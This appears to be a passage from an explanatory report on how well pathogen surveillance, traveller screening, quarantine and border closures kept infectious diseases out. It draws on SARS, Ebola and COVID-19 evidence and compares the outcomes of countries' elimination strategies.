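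The first two rows come from Grimm's simulations in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. Grimm expects results within a day for swabs and two days for wastewater. If infections double every five days, swabs would give a warning about a week earlier than wastewater, for an extra $34 million a year. The two methods cover different sets of pathogens, so swabs could not simply replace wastewater.

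The last two rows come from McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, who compared wastewater from Boston's airport with wastewater from a city treatment plant. Human viruses' share of the genetic material was about 13 times as large in the aircraft samples, probably because these contained fewer bacteria from sewers. The analysis covered four days of samples at one airport. Pooled aircraft waste also comes from far fewer people than a city's sewage, so it is more likely to miss a rare infection. McLaren and Grimm both work for the group now called SecureBio Detection, which develops this kind of monitoring. Other researchers have yet to test Grimm's figures in a working monitoring system.

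These costs look small compared with the extra time they could provide. If the city in the example has 5 million people, one infection per 1,000 people means 5,000 infections, and 36 infected travellers have already left. Finding the virus at one infection per 10,000 people would take about ten times as much sequencing, or roughly $10,000 for each sample of city wastewater, but the warning would come 17 days earlier, when about 4 infected travellers had left. Stopping 90 per cent of travel gains the same 17 days. But the source city has to do the sequencing, and most cities do not.

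The price of testing wastewater is falling. Adalja and colleagues cite a Houston programme that can test a sample for as little as $500. At that price, testing twice a week would cost about $52,000 a year for one sewer network and $52 million for 1,000 networks.

The United States is nevertheless spending less on genomic surveillance. CDC's budget for it averaged about $360 million a year from 2020 to 2025, which paid for some 1,500 sites covering 45 per cent of the population. It fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president's request for 2027 is $70 million. In the same request, CDC seeks support for Biothreat Radar, a system that would include metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. The plan is for results within 24 hours, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology*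 (2026). The country may therefore improve detection at its airports while losing surveillance coverage in its cities.

Fast laboratory results are also useless if nobody passes them on. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programmes do not routinely share their data with the nearest city. They also found that there is still very little work on detecting engineered pathogens in wastewater, and that most of it is privately funded. No country has a system that can reliably detect every growing threat, although Esvelt may be right that sequencing could do so in principle.

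### False alarms

Earlier warnings rest on weaker evidence. During the 2026 football World Cup, the company Biobot Analytics tested wastewater from 14 American sites for more than 3,000 viruses. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) reports that rubella appeared at one site. The amount stayed flat over time, and the sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. The company then learned that a facility in the area made rubella products, and concluded that the virus had most likely come from there.

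The detection did not lead to any closures. Repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake, because the virus really was in the sewage. To recognise it, investigators had to know what else was in the neighbourhood. If the virus had been unfamiliar, they would have had no vaccine strain to compare it with.

A stricter test reduces false alarms but misses real infections. When Wade and colleagues counted a sample as positive only if it gave a stronger signal, the share of flights from Britain testing positive for the COVID-19 virus fell from 72 to 47 per cent. But of the 77 samples that the stricter rule would have excluded, 62 contained enough of the virus to sequence. For early warning, the looser rule was clearly better, at least for this virus.

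Even a very accurate test gives many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose 20 airports each test one sample a day, one test in 1,000 gives a false positive, and a dangerous new pathogen arrives once in ten years. The airports would have about 73 false alarms for every real one. If they checked each positive with a second, independent test that wrongly confirmed one false positive in 100, they would have fewer than one false alarm per decade.

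A government can reasonably wait for confirmation if it comes quickly. In the example, the number of infected travellers rises from 7 to between 9 and 10 during a two-day wait for a second test, but to 130 during a three-week wait to learn how many patients die. A government that insists on knowing the death rate before it acts has largely given up on keeping the disease out.

A country that closes its border because of a false alarm loses trade and tourism, and strands people on both sides. Its citizens may take the next warning less seriously, and the country that reported the outbreak has less reason to report another. Under the International Health Regulations, health measures should not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives that give the same protection. It is hard to show that a closure meets this standard when the disease may not exist.

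Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely closure is to work. Closing makes sense if

p × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the warning is real, s is the chance that closure would then keep the disease out, L is the loss from an epidemic, and C is the cost of staying closed until better evidence arrives. Suppose an epidemic would cost 100 times as much as the closure. An island with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the disease out should close if the warning has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being real. A travel hub with a 5 per cent chance should wait until it is 20 per cent sure, unless the delay alone would be worth the cost.

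## How many infected travellers screening and quarantine miss

Even a closed border lets some people in, so whether the country stays free of infection depends on how many infected arrivals screening and quarantine catch. Screening catches few of them, but a long quarantine catches nearly all, provided symptoms appear before it ends.

### Why two checks miss the same people

Suppose 100 infected people go to an airport, 30 with a fever and 70 still incubating the disease. A thermal scanner that detects 70 per cent of fevers stops 21 people before the flight. A second scanner at the destination stops about six of the nine feverish passengers the first one missed. The 70 who were incubating the disease pass both scanners unless they fall ill on the plane, so the two scanners together catch only about 27 of the 100.

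*Effectiveness of traveller screening for emerging pathogens is shaped by epidemiology* (Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith, 2015) assumed the same 70 per cent accuracy and also found that most of the benefit of fever checks on arrival came from catching travellers whose fever the scanners had missed at departure. *What effect might border screening have on preventing importation of COVID-19* (Bays, Bennett and Finnie, 2022) instead modelled an error-free check that detects everyone whose incubation period is over, and applied it on arrival to people who had already passed it at departure. At best it found 35 per cent of travellers with influenza, 10 per cent with SARS, 9 per cent with COVID-19 and 3 per cent with Ebola. Influenza has the shortest incubation period, so travellers infected with it are the most likely to fall ill during a flight.

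Real screening programmes have found very few cases. The table gives some of the counts that Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith collected.

| Outbreak | Place | Travellers checked | Held for a closer look | Infected people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | Auckland, arrivals | 456,518 | 406 | 4 |
| Influenza, 2009 | Sydney, arrivals | 625,147 | 5,845 | 3 |
| Influenza, 2009 | Tokyo, arrivals | 471,733 | 805 | 15 |
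| SARS, 2003 | Australia, arrivals | 1,840,000 | 794 | 0 |
| SARS, 2003 | Singapore, arrivals | 442,973 | 176 | 0 |
| Ebola, 2014 | Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, departures | 36,000 | 77 | 0 |

A zero in the last column doesn't prove that screening failed, because there may have been no infected travellers to find. Taiwan's experience with SARS is better evidence because Taiwan both scanned and quarantined arrivals from affected areas. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* (Bell, 2004) reports that doctors diagnosed probable or suspected SARS in 21 of 80,813 quarantined travellers, and that the scanners had detected none of the 21.

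Across five places, including Taiwan, thermal scanners checked more than 35 million arrivals and detected no SARS cases, while 45 million health declarations helped detect four. The incubation period explains only part of this, because in a survey of 72 imported SARS cases, 42 per cent of the patients had symptoms by the day they entered the country, although some may have arrived before screening began.

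Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith assumed in their model that one in four travellers who knew they had been exposed would admit it on a questionnaire. For Ebola, SARS and other diseases with long incubation periods, questionnaires accounted for at least half of the modelled detections while an epidemic was growing. But screeners cannot ask about exposure to a new pathogen until researchers know how people catch it. Researchers had not established this for MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, so questionnaires contributed nothing to its detection in the model.

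Combining the methods still misses many infected travellers. In their later COVID-19 model, Gostic and colleagues estimated that fever checks and questionnaires at both departure and arrival would catch a median of 30 per cent of infected travellers in a growing epidemic, with a plausible range of 10 to 53 per cent. This was the best case, with only 5 per cent of infections too mild to notice. With more such infections, the median fell to as little as 10 per cent.

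### Four travellers with Ebola

In *Epidemiology and Risk Profile of Ebola Cases Outside Africa, 1976–May 2026*, Van Zandvoort, Procter and colleagues (2026) searched for every confirmed Ebola case outside Africa that came from a human epidemic, and found 28. Of these, 21 were patients with known infections who were carried by air ambulance, and three were health workers infected by patients in Spain or the United States. The other four flew home on ordinary flights during the West African epidemic of 2014–16, when staff in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone screened about 300,000 departing travellers. All four passed the checks on departure and arrival.

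According to the study, none of the four had symptoms at either check. The case of a British nurse is less clear. She developed a fever and felt unwell on her flight home, but staff at Heathrow let her through after six normal temperature readings.

Events after arrival mattered more. A man from Liberia flew to the United States four days after he was exposed to Ebola and fell ill four days after landing. An emergency department sent him home with a fever, and two nurses caught Ebola while treating him after he came back. The other three travellers were health workers who had treated Ebola patients and knew which symptoms to watch for. They reported their symptoms to the authorities and infected no one.

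Nearly all of the 300,000 travellers were healthy, so four in 300,000 is not the share of infected travellers that screening missed. Nobody knows how many infected people stayed at home because they expected a check. ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, counts this deterrent among the benefits of exit screening but accepts that screening cannot fully stop exported cases. In the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, an Ebola virus, European countries had by July largely settled on monitoring people with known exposure instead of routinely screening arrivals (Dunning, Binetti and colleagues, 2026, *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus*).

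### Quarantine as a race with the incubation period

Quarantine gives an infection time to show itself. If staff rely on symptoms alone, they miss everyone whose incubation period outlasts the quarantine.

Take a disease with a median incubation period of five days and 1 per cent of incubation periods longer than 14 days, close to the COVID-19 figures from a pooled analysis of 181 cases that *Social Intervention by the Numbers* cites. Assume that incubation periods follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most people then fall ill within a few days of the median, but a few take much longer. The standard deviation of the logarithms is

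σ = ln(14/5) / 2.33 = 0.44,

because 1 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A quarantine of q days misses a share

1 − Φ(ln(q/m) / σ),

where m is the median incubation period and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Now suppose that every incubation period doubles, so that m is ten days and σ stays the same.

| Length of quarantine | Share missed, median 5 days | Share missed, median 10 days |
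|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 22% | 79% |
| 10 days | 6% | 50% |
| 14 days | 1% | 22% |
| 21 days | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 28 days | under 0.1% | 1% |

If the incubation period doubles, the share of infected travellers that a 14-day quarantine misses rises from 1 to 22 per cent, and only a 28-day quarantine brings it back to 1 per cent. These figures assume that people catch the disease on the day they arrive. If they caught it three days earlier, the 14-day quarantine would miss about 12 per cent rather than 22. But in a growing epidemic, many travellers will have caught it only recently.

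Bays and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled real diseases. In their model, a perfect check after eight days of isolation detected 98 per cent of infected travellers with SARS and 94 per cent with COVID-19, but only 62 per cent with Ebola. These figures may be too high for a growing epidemic, because the model assumed that travellers were equally likely to have been exposed on any day before the flight.

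Some infected travellers whom a quarantine misses will not infect others. Staff may never identify people who don't develop symptoms, but those people may stop being infectious before their release. *Quantifying the impact of quarantine duration on COVID-19 transmission* therefore bases the right length of quarantine on when people are infectious as well as on the incubation period.

The longest incubation periods are also the hardest to measure. *The incubation period of COVID-19*, a study of 11,545 patients in China, found that 10.2 per cent had incubation periods of more than 14 days and 2.1 per cent of more than 21 days. The 14-day figure is ten times the 1 per cent from the pooled analysis, even though COVID-19 is one of the most closely studied diseases in history.

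Officials facing a new disease would know much less about its incubation period. When Gostic, Kucharski and Lloyd-Smith built their model, the estimate for MERS came from 23 cases and the estimate for Marburg virus from five. If 1 per cent of incubation periods exceed 14 days, there is a 79 per cent chance that a sample of 23 cases will include none that long. Early samples also tend to make the incubation period look too short, because the people who take longest to fall ill have not yet done so. It is therefore safer to begin with a long quarantine and shorten it as evidence comes in.

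### What testing adds

A laboratory test can find an infection before symptoms begin, so quarantine with testing doesn't have to outlast the incubation period. In the example with a ten-day median incubation period, a test at the end of a 14-day quarantine would reduce the share of infected travellers missed from 22 per cent to 1 per cent if it detected about 95 per cent of those who still felt well. That detection rate is plausible if the virus becomes detectable early. The test will help much less if a disease with a longer incubation period also stays undetectable for longer.

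A single test at the airport is even less effective. In *A fundamental limit to the effectiveness of traveller screening with molecular tests*, Bubar, Middleton and colleagues (2025) modelled an ideal pre-departure test that gave instant results and detected every infection with a viral load above PCR's detection limit.

| Disease | Infected travellers found | Share of later transmission prevented |
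|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3% | 3% |
| Ebola | 11% | 10% |
| COVID-19 | 48% | 40% |
| Influenza A | 71% | 60% |

The share of infected travellers detected overstates the benefit of testing, because the test misses the most recent infections, and those people have most of their infectious period ahead of them. In the COVID-19 simulations, an undetected traveller would go on to infect 2.5 people on average, compared with 1.8 for a detected one. Testing delayed a COVID-19 outbreak by 4.8 days on average, and by less than a week in about three-quarters of the simulations.

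SARS was also difficult to detect with tests. In the first days of illness, 50 to 80 per cent of patients tested negative on nose and throat samples, possibly because the virus starts to multiply deeper in the lungs. A new pathogen could pose the same problem. Laboratories need its genetic sequence to develop a test, and officials need to know which part of the body to sample and how soon after infection the test works before they can rely on a negative result. They can learn this only by testing the same patients repeatedly. Until then, a negative test is a poor reason to release anyone from quarantine early.

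Tests work best as an addition to quarantine. *Estimating the impact of control measures to prevent outbreaks of COVID-19* modelled one flight a day from Australia to New Zealand during a growing Australian outbreak. With masks on the plane as the only measure, the median time to an outbreak in New Zealand was about ten weeks. Masks, contact tracing, and testing before the flight and three times after it extended this to 1.5 years. A 14-day quarantine with one test before the flight extended it to 4.9 years, and a 21-day quarantine almost eliminated the risk.

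### What the Cochrane reviewers found

Cochrane's 2021 review, *Can international travel-related control measures contain the spread*, looked for evidence on all these measures in studies published up to November 2020. It covers 62 studies, of which 49 were models and only 13 used observations of real travellers.

| Measure | Studies | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Travel restrictions | 31 models | Delay of less than 1 day to 85 days |
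| Screening for symptoms or exposure | Models | 1–53% of cases detected |
| Screening for symptoms or exposure | Observations | 0–100% of cases detected, under 54% in all but one study |
| Screening with laboratory tests | Observations | 58–90% of cases detected |
| Quarantine | 12 models | 450 to over 64,000 fewer cases |
| Quarantine with screening | 7 models, 4 observational studies | 68–92% of cases detected in the observational studies |

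The reviewers rated the certainty of most of this evidence as low or very low, where "very low" meant that the true effect was likely to differ substantially from the published one. They doubted that the models used suitable assumptions and thought that many modellers had not explored uncertainty properly. In the observational studies, they questioned how researchers had chosen the travellers and decided who was infected. Researchers can count an infected traveller as missed only if someone later discovers the infection, so some of the detection rates are probably too high. That may be partly why the observed rates for laboratory tests exceed the 48 per cent that Bubar and colleagues calculated for an ideal test.

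The ranges are also wide because they combine very different policies and countries. "Quarantine" covers both five days at home and 14 days under guard, and a model of a country with many travellers will predict more prevented cases than a model of one with few. Low certainty therefore does not mean that the measures have little effect. The reviewers concluded that quarantine would probably prevent most transmission from travellers if it lasted long enough and people followed the rules, and that symptom checks alone were probably ineffective.

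### How the virus escaped from quarantine hotels

Australia and New Zealand provide some of the best real-world evidence on strict quarantine. Both made returning travellers spend 14 days in guarded facilities, mostly city hotels, and take PCR tests. There was so little COVID-19 outside these facilities that officials could often trace a new case back to one of them.

*Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID‐19 outbreaks* (Grout, Katar and colleagues, 2021) counted a failure whenever a border worker, a health worker or someone in the community caught the virus through the quarantine system. It found 32 failures among 5,206 infected arrivals in Australia and New Zealand up to 15 June 2021, or 6.1 per 1,000 (plausible range 4.0 to 8.3). New Zealand's rate was about twice Australia's, perhaps because its quarantine was worse or because it tested border workers for longer and so found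 more failures.

About 99.4 per cent of infected arrivals thus caused no known quarantine failure. This is slightly better than the 99 per cent that Nishiura and colleagues calculated for 8.6 days of influenza quarantine, and far above the roughly 80 per cent that quarantine needed to prevent in the model by Arino and colleagues. Even 95 per cent would be a good result for a country with its own epidemic, according to *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*. But at that rate, New Zealand's quarantine would have released about 48 of its 955 infected arrivals into a country with no other cases.

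If quarantine fails once for every 163 infected arrivals, a country that admits 100 infected travellers has a 54 per cent chance of avoiding any failure, and one that admits 1,000 has almost no chance. The true failure rate was probably higher, because many escaped infections die out before anyone notices them. Early in New Zealand's epidemic, only 19 per cent of virus introductions led to more than one further case. The harm also varied widely between failures. One failure in Australia started Victoria's second wave, which killed more than 800 people, and the 32 failures together led to nine lockdowns.

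#### Workers and neighbouring rooms

Border and quarantine workers often carried the virus into the community. According to *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19*, New Zealand had 14 known border failures between July 2020 and March 2021. Six began with an infected quarantine worker and three with travellers infecting one another inside a facility. The other five began with port workers, aircrew or other border staff, or had no known cause. The same study attributes all 12 Australian failures in this period to border workers.

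*COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems* (Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues, 2022) used unpublished reports from Australian health departments for a slightly longer period, and attributed only about half of the failures to workers and the rest to travellers. The difference matters because the two routes need different remedies. A longer quarantine makes it less likely that travellers are released too early, but it doesn't stop a guard from taking the virus home after a shift, which vaccinating the guard makes less likely.

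Quarantine can also be too short for people infected inside the hotel. Someone who catches the virus from the next room on day ten of a 14-day quarantine has been infected for only four days when it ends. For the disease with a five-day median incubation period, about 70 per cent of such people would not yet have symptoms.

#### What governments changed

New Zealand began vaccinating border workers in February 2021 and had vaccinated all its quarantine staff by June, although more than 1,600 other front-line border workers were still unvaccinated at the end of that month. It also began keeping passengers from the same flight together, so they could not infect people who had arrived on other days. In Australia, testing people two days after their release became typical, and some states barred quarantine staff from taking second jobs. Both countries temporarily restricted arrivals from India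 and other high-risk places in April 2021. Grout and colleagues thought the most direct way to reduce the risk was to reduce the number of infected people arriving.

The effect of each change is unknown, because there were too few failures for Grout and colleagues to measure the trend and several changes came at about the same time. In simulations by Zachreson and colleagues, a vaccine given to all travellers and staff had to be more than 60 per cent effective just to offset a rise in R from 3 to 6, roughly the difference between the original virus and the Delta variant. So better protection could have been working even if the number of failures stayed the same.

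Victoria cited the success of Howard Springs, a former workers' camp near Darwin, when it announced its own purpose-built quarantine facility. Howard Springs had no failures, but that is weak evidence that it contained infection better than hotels did. The whole Northern Territory received only 153 infected travellers, and at Australia's average failure rate the territory would have had a 45 per cent chance of no failures anyway. The camp's separate units and open air are still good reasons to expect less spread than in a hotel with shared corridors.

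### Why the world contained SARS

Airport screening found almost no travellers with SARS, and more than half of the known imported cases fell ill only after entering the country. Yet health workers contained the disease in 2003 without a vaccine. Its R of about 2 to 4 was close to that of early COVID-19, so R can't explain why SARS was contained and COVID-19 wasn't.

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, provide an explanation. They define θ (theta) as the share of transmission that comes from people before they have symptoms, or from people who never have any. If health workers isolate a fraction e of patients as soon as symptoms begin, R falls to

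R × (1 − e + eθ).

With perfect isolation, e is 1 and this becomes R × θ, the number of people each case infects while showing no symptoms. Isolation alone can stop an epidemic only if that number is below 1, that is, if θ is below 1/R.

If health workers promptly isolate 90 per cent of patients with a disease that has an R of 6 and a θ of 5 per cent, R falls to 0.87 and the epidemic ends. For a disease with an R of 2 and a θ of 60 per cent, the same effort leaves R at 1.28 and the epidemic keeps growing. The first disease is easier to stop even though it is three times as transmissible. The table gives Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four real diseases.

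| Disease | R | Transmission without symptoms (θ) | What could control an outbreak in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | Effective isolation of patients |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | up to 20% | Isolation and contact tracing |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | Neither would have done much |

The model assumes that isolation begins the moment symptoms appear. Any delay has the same effect as a larger θ, because patients keep infecting people while they wait. Delay mattered less for SARS, because infectiousness seemed to peak in the second week of illness, when many patients were already in hospital. Even so, Bell reports that patients in Singapore who were isolated sooner infected fewer people. He concludes that where resources are limited, border screening should not divert them from finding and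 isolating patients inside the country.

Health workers had much less time to isolate people with COVID-19 before they infected others. One estimate, cited in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, is that between a third and a half of transmission happened before symptoms. According to the paper, this share changes during an epidemic. As patients isolate sooner, people without symptoms cause a larger share of the remaining infections, so a figure from later in an outbreak can make a disease look harder to control than it was at the start.

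The timing of infectiousness also affects how many people a missed traveller infects. If R is 3 and θ, the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms, is 10 per cent, a traveller who passes every check and isolates at the first symptom infects 0.3 people on average. If θ is 40 per cent, the same traveller infects 1.2, and contact tracers have to find those people before they infect others.

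## Border closures in the COVID-19 pandemic

Isolating patients was not enough to stop COVID-19, but several places kept it out, or reduced cases to zero and kept them there, for one to nearly three years. All of them restricted their borders. Most also used lockdowns, mass testing or contact tracing, and many were remote or unusually well governed, so border restrictions may explain only part of their success.

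### How places kept the virus out

New Zealand already had infections when it closed its border to most foreigners on 20 March 2020. Its first outbreak ended in early June, after 1,504 reported cases and 22 deaths. *Early intervention is the key to success in COVID-19 control* models this outbreak and estimates that the strictest lockdown cut R to 0.35. In the model, starting that lockdown five days earlier would have prevented about 500 cases and ten deaths, more than any tested change in the timing of border measures. The lockdown eliminated the virus, and the closed border and guarded quarantine then stopped most infected travellers from bringing it back.

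Australia closed to foreigners on the same day and also combined hotel quarantine with lockdowns, mass testing and contact tracing. Taiwan needed no lockdown and, according to Boyd and colleagues, relied on early screening, masks, contact tracing and home quarantine with "digital fencing", which uses phone signals to detect people who leave. China required arrivals to spend 14 days in a quarantine facility, seven days at home and seven more under monitoring. It kept quarantine hotel staff and others in high-risk jobs in closed "bubbles", and locked down places that had outbreaks.

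Tuvalu closed its borders in March 2020 and had its first outbreak in November 2022. *Responding to COVID-19 on the outer islands of Tuvalu* reports that the government also sent people from the main island back to their home islands, which raised the outer islands' population by 35 per cent. Other parts of the Pacific did much worse. By December 2021 the region's island countries and territories had recorded 2,435 COVID-19 deaths, and *Time-discrete SIR model for COVID-19 in Fiji* lists Fiji, French Polynesia, Papua New Guinea, Guam and New Caledonia as the worst affected.

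### Six Pacific neighbours

The US-affiliated Pacific islands offer a better comparison than most places because they had similar health problems and received American vaccines and treatments, but chose different border rules. *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* (Cash McGinley, Hancock and colleagues, 2023) compiles the islands' records up to November 2022. The death rates below are the paper's death counts divided by population.

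| Place | Border policy | First wide local spread | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | Open, with home quarantine allowed from May 2020 | August 2020 | 265 |
| Northern Mariana Islands | Open, with at least 5 days in a quarantine facility | October 2021 | 87 |
| Palau | Closed, then vaccination instead of quarantine from July 2021 | January 2022 | 40 |
| American Samoa | Closed, with quarantine for returning residents | February 2022 | 68 |
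| Federated States of Micronesia | Closed, with quarantine for returning residents | July 2022 | 56 |
| Marshall Islands | Closed, with quarantine for returning residents | August 2022 | 29 |

Guam's death rate was at least three times that of any of the other islands, partly because the virus had been spreading there for more than two years, compared with about four months in the Marshall Islands. The delay also gave the other islands time to vaccinate people. Per 100,000 residents, Guam's first wave peaked at 474 new cases a week and 60 people in hospital. The Marshall Islands reached 13,223 new cases a week, about 28 times as many, but only 64 people in hospital. Vaccines and antiviral drugs probably explain much of the drop in hospital patients relative to cases, though Omicron was also milder and wider testing found more mild cases.

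The Northern Mariana Islands never closed their borders but avoided widespread local transmission for about 19 months. They eliminated a small outbreak in March 2020 with a strict lockdown, then required every traveller to spend at least five days in a quarantine facility and take a test. Guam, by contrast, let travellers quarantine at home. The difference suggests that supervised quarantine can provide much of the protection that people attribute to border closures, at least where few travellers arrive.

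Places that closed their borders still needed quarantine, because residents had to come home. In American Samoa, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, the virus reached the community through quarantine facilities. In Micronesia this happened shortly before 1 August 2022, the date on which the government had planned to end quarantine.

### Closed provinces in an open country

Some Canadian provinces and territories restricted travel from the rest of the country. Newfoundland and Labrador, with about 520,000 people, barred most non-residents from 4 May 2020 and required those it admitted to isolate for 14 days. *Modelling the impact of travel restrictions on COVID-19 cases* (Hurford, Rahman and Loredo-Osti, 2021) estimated that the ban reduced cases over the next nine weeks by 92 per cent. The province reported two cases in that period, and the model predicted an average of one to four with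 the ban and 14 to 48 without it, depending on how much contact residents had.

However, the 92 per cent figure mostly reflects Hurford and colleagues' assumption that the ban cut the number of infected travellers who failed to isolate by the same percentage, in line with the fall in airport passengers. Without the ban, most later cases in the model came from these travellers or the people they infected, whereas with it almost all came from chains of infection that had begun with residents before 4 May. The more useful result is that the ban reduced the number of cases that bad luck could cause. With contact at 60 per cent of its normal level, the upper end of the predicted range was 79 cases without the ban and 17 with it.

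On 3 July 2020 Canada's four Atlantic provinces formed the "Atlantic bubble", which let their residents travel among them without isolating. By then Newfoundland and Labrador had recorded 261 cases and three deaths, according to *Is it safe to lift COVID-19 travel bans?*. People from elsewhere in Canada could enter the bubble only in exceptional circumstances and had to quarantine for 14 days. *Community perspectives on COVID-19 outbreak and public health* describes how Nunavut used a travel ban, permission letters and isolation hubs to keep the virus out until November 2020.

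Quebec and Ontario had about 60 per cent of Canada's people but about 85 per cent of its COVID-19 deaths by mid-December 2020. The Atlantic provinces and the north had the same national government and foreign-travel rules, but they also had fewer large cities and far fewer travellers. British Columbia rarely restricted travel from other provinces in the first year, yet it had only about 13 deaths per 100,000 people by mid-December, compared with about 90 in Quebec (both rates are calculated from the counts in *Regional Variability in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rate in Canada, February–December 2020*). A province could therefore avoid Quebec's death toll without closing its internal borders, although only the Atlantic provinces and the north went for long periods with no local cases.

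### What Australia's bans did to importations

Australia banned foreigners arriving from China on 1 February 2020, from Iran on 1 March, from South Korea on 5 March, from Italy on 11 March and from everywhere on 20 March. In *Should international borders re-open?*, Liebig, Najeebullah and colleagues (2021) estimated how many infected people arrived between January and June 2020, and how many would have arrived with open borders. They forecast normal travel from five years of arrival records and corrected each country's infection rate using infections found in travellers. They estimated that about 6,000 infected people arrived with the bans and about 48,700 would have arrived without them, a reduction of 88 per cent (plausible range 83 to 91 per cent).

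The effect of Australia's travel bans depended on who was travelling. Imported cases from South Korea fell by 94 per cent, but those from Iran fell by only 33 per cent, or 14 cases, because most arrivals from Iran were Australian citizens or residents, who were exempt.

The bans account for only part of the 88 per cent. In February, only a fifth of the usual number of citizens and residents came back from China, although the ban did not apply to them. The forecast also assumes that foreigners would have kept visiting at their usual rate, when many would have stayed at home because of the pandemic.

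Even a lasting cut of 88 per cent in infected arrivals would delay an epidemic by only about three doubling times, or 15 days if infections double every five days. Australia suppressed the virus for far longer, so quarantine and domestic measures must account for much of the delay. The travel bans made those measures manageable by reducing the number of infected arrivals. Liebig and colleagues estimated that 15 to 22 infected people arrived each day from late March to the end of April, and about three a day in May and June. If quarantine fails once for every 163 infected arrivals, as it did in Australia and New Zealand, then 20 arrivals a day cause a failure about every eight days and three a day cause one about every 54 days. Contact tracers can contain one small outbreak every two months, but would struggle with a new one each week.

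### How elimination ended

| Place | Border closure | End of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 20 March 2020 to 26 February 2022 | Government announced easing in October 2021 |
| Australia | From 20 March 2020 | National policy changed on 11 October 2021 |
| Taiwan | On and off from 19 March 2020 to 31 August 2021 | Quarantine ended in October 2022 |
| Atlantic Canada | Newfoundland and Labrador from 4 May 2020 | Omicron spread from December 2021 |
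| Tuvalu | From March 2020 | Local spread began in November 2022 |
| China | Long quarantine instead of a full ban | Government gave up the policy in December 2022 |

More transmissible variants made elimination harder while vaccines made it less necessary. Martignoni and colleagues give a formula for the first effect. If strict measures hold R below 1, the time needed to bring infections down from I₁ to I₂ is

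ln(I₁/I₂) / (γ(1 − R)),

where γ is the daily recovery rate. Suppose people are infectious for five days on average, so that γ is 0.2, and an outbreak has 100 infections when the lockdown begins. With R at 0.35, as in New Zealand's first lockdown, infections fall to one in about 35 days. If a new variant is twice as transmissible, the same lockdown leaves R at 0.7 and takes 77 days. If it is three times as transmissible, R is 1.05 and the lockdown never ends the outbreak.

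Outbreaks also become more frequent, because more travellers are infected and each infected traveller is more likely to start an outbreak. A place that locks down for 35 days in every 300 spends 88 per cent of its time under mild restrictions, compared with 23 per cent for a place that locks down for 77 days in every 100. Melbourne came close to the second case in 2021, when it left an 11-week lockdown while Victoria had 2,232 new cases a day. The lockdown had not eliminated Delta, and the government reopened because enough people had been vaccinated.

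Deaths rose in several places after they reopened. *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy* puts Australian deaths in the first three months of 2022 about 40 per cent above the 2016–19 average. This figure is probably too high because the average doesn't account for a growing and ageing population. Reliable death counts are scarce in China, so *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* used online searches about mourning and funerals. It estimated 1.5 million fewer deaths than expected from January 2020 to November 2022, followed by a steep rise over the next three months.

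New Zealand's cumulative excess mortality stayed below zero until April 2023, more than a year after the border reopened to most travellers, so the country had avoided many deaths rather than just postponing them. In March 2026, a royal commission concluded that New Zealand's response was among the best in the world, according to a news report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two* notes that the commission also recommended presenting elimination as temporary in future. In July, the New Zealand Government's *Government responses to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026) emphasised the inquiry's finding that restrictions had lasted longer than necessary, against public health advice. This summary is partisan, as the statement also attacks the previous government. The finding concerns when to stop elimination, not whether to attempt it.

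### Deaths in 193 jurisdictions

Boyd and colleagues compared age-adjusted excess mortality across 193 sovereign jurisdictions in 2020 and 2021. They identified five with an explicit exclusion or elimination strategy: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. These averaged −2.1 excess deaths per 100,000 people, or slightly fewer deaths than expected, while the other 188 averaged 166.5. Islands averaged 64.8, compared with 194.3 elsewhere.

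The team measured closure with an Oxford University index whose top level means a ban on arrivals from everywhere. Among the 39 islands that reached this level, those that stayed there longer had lower excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.624. The length of closure statistically accounts for about 39 per cent of the variation in excess mortality. Among 120 places that were not islands, the correlation was only −0.127 and could easily have arisen by chance. How early a place closed showed no clear relation with excess mortality in either group.

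After adjusting for income, Boyd and colleagues found that 100 more days of border closure were associated with a fall in an island's excess mortality from, say, 125 to about 85 per 100,000. When they then adjusted for government corruption in the 19 islands with data, the fall was from 125 to only about 111 and was no longer statistically significant. Islands with less corrupt governments had lower mortality, perhaps because those governments ran quarantine, testing and hospitals better. But with only 19 islands, the study can hardly separate the effect of good government from that of long closure.

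Comparing places that closed with places that never did makes closure look worse. The table shows average excess deaths per 100,000 people.

| Time at the top level of closure | Islands | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 98.0 |
| Less than the median | 102.8 | 203.9 |
| More than the median | 42.3 | 220.6 |

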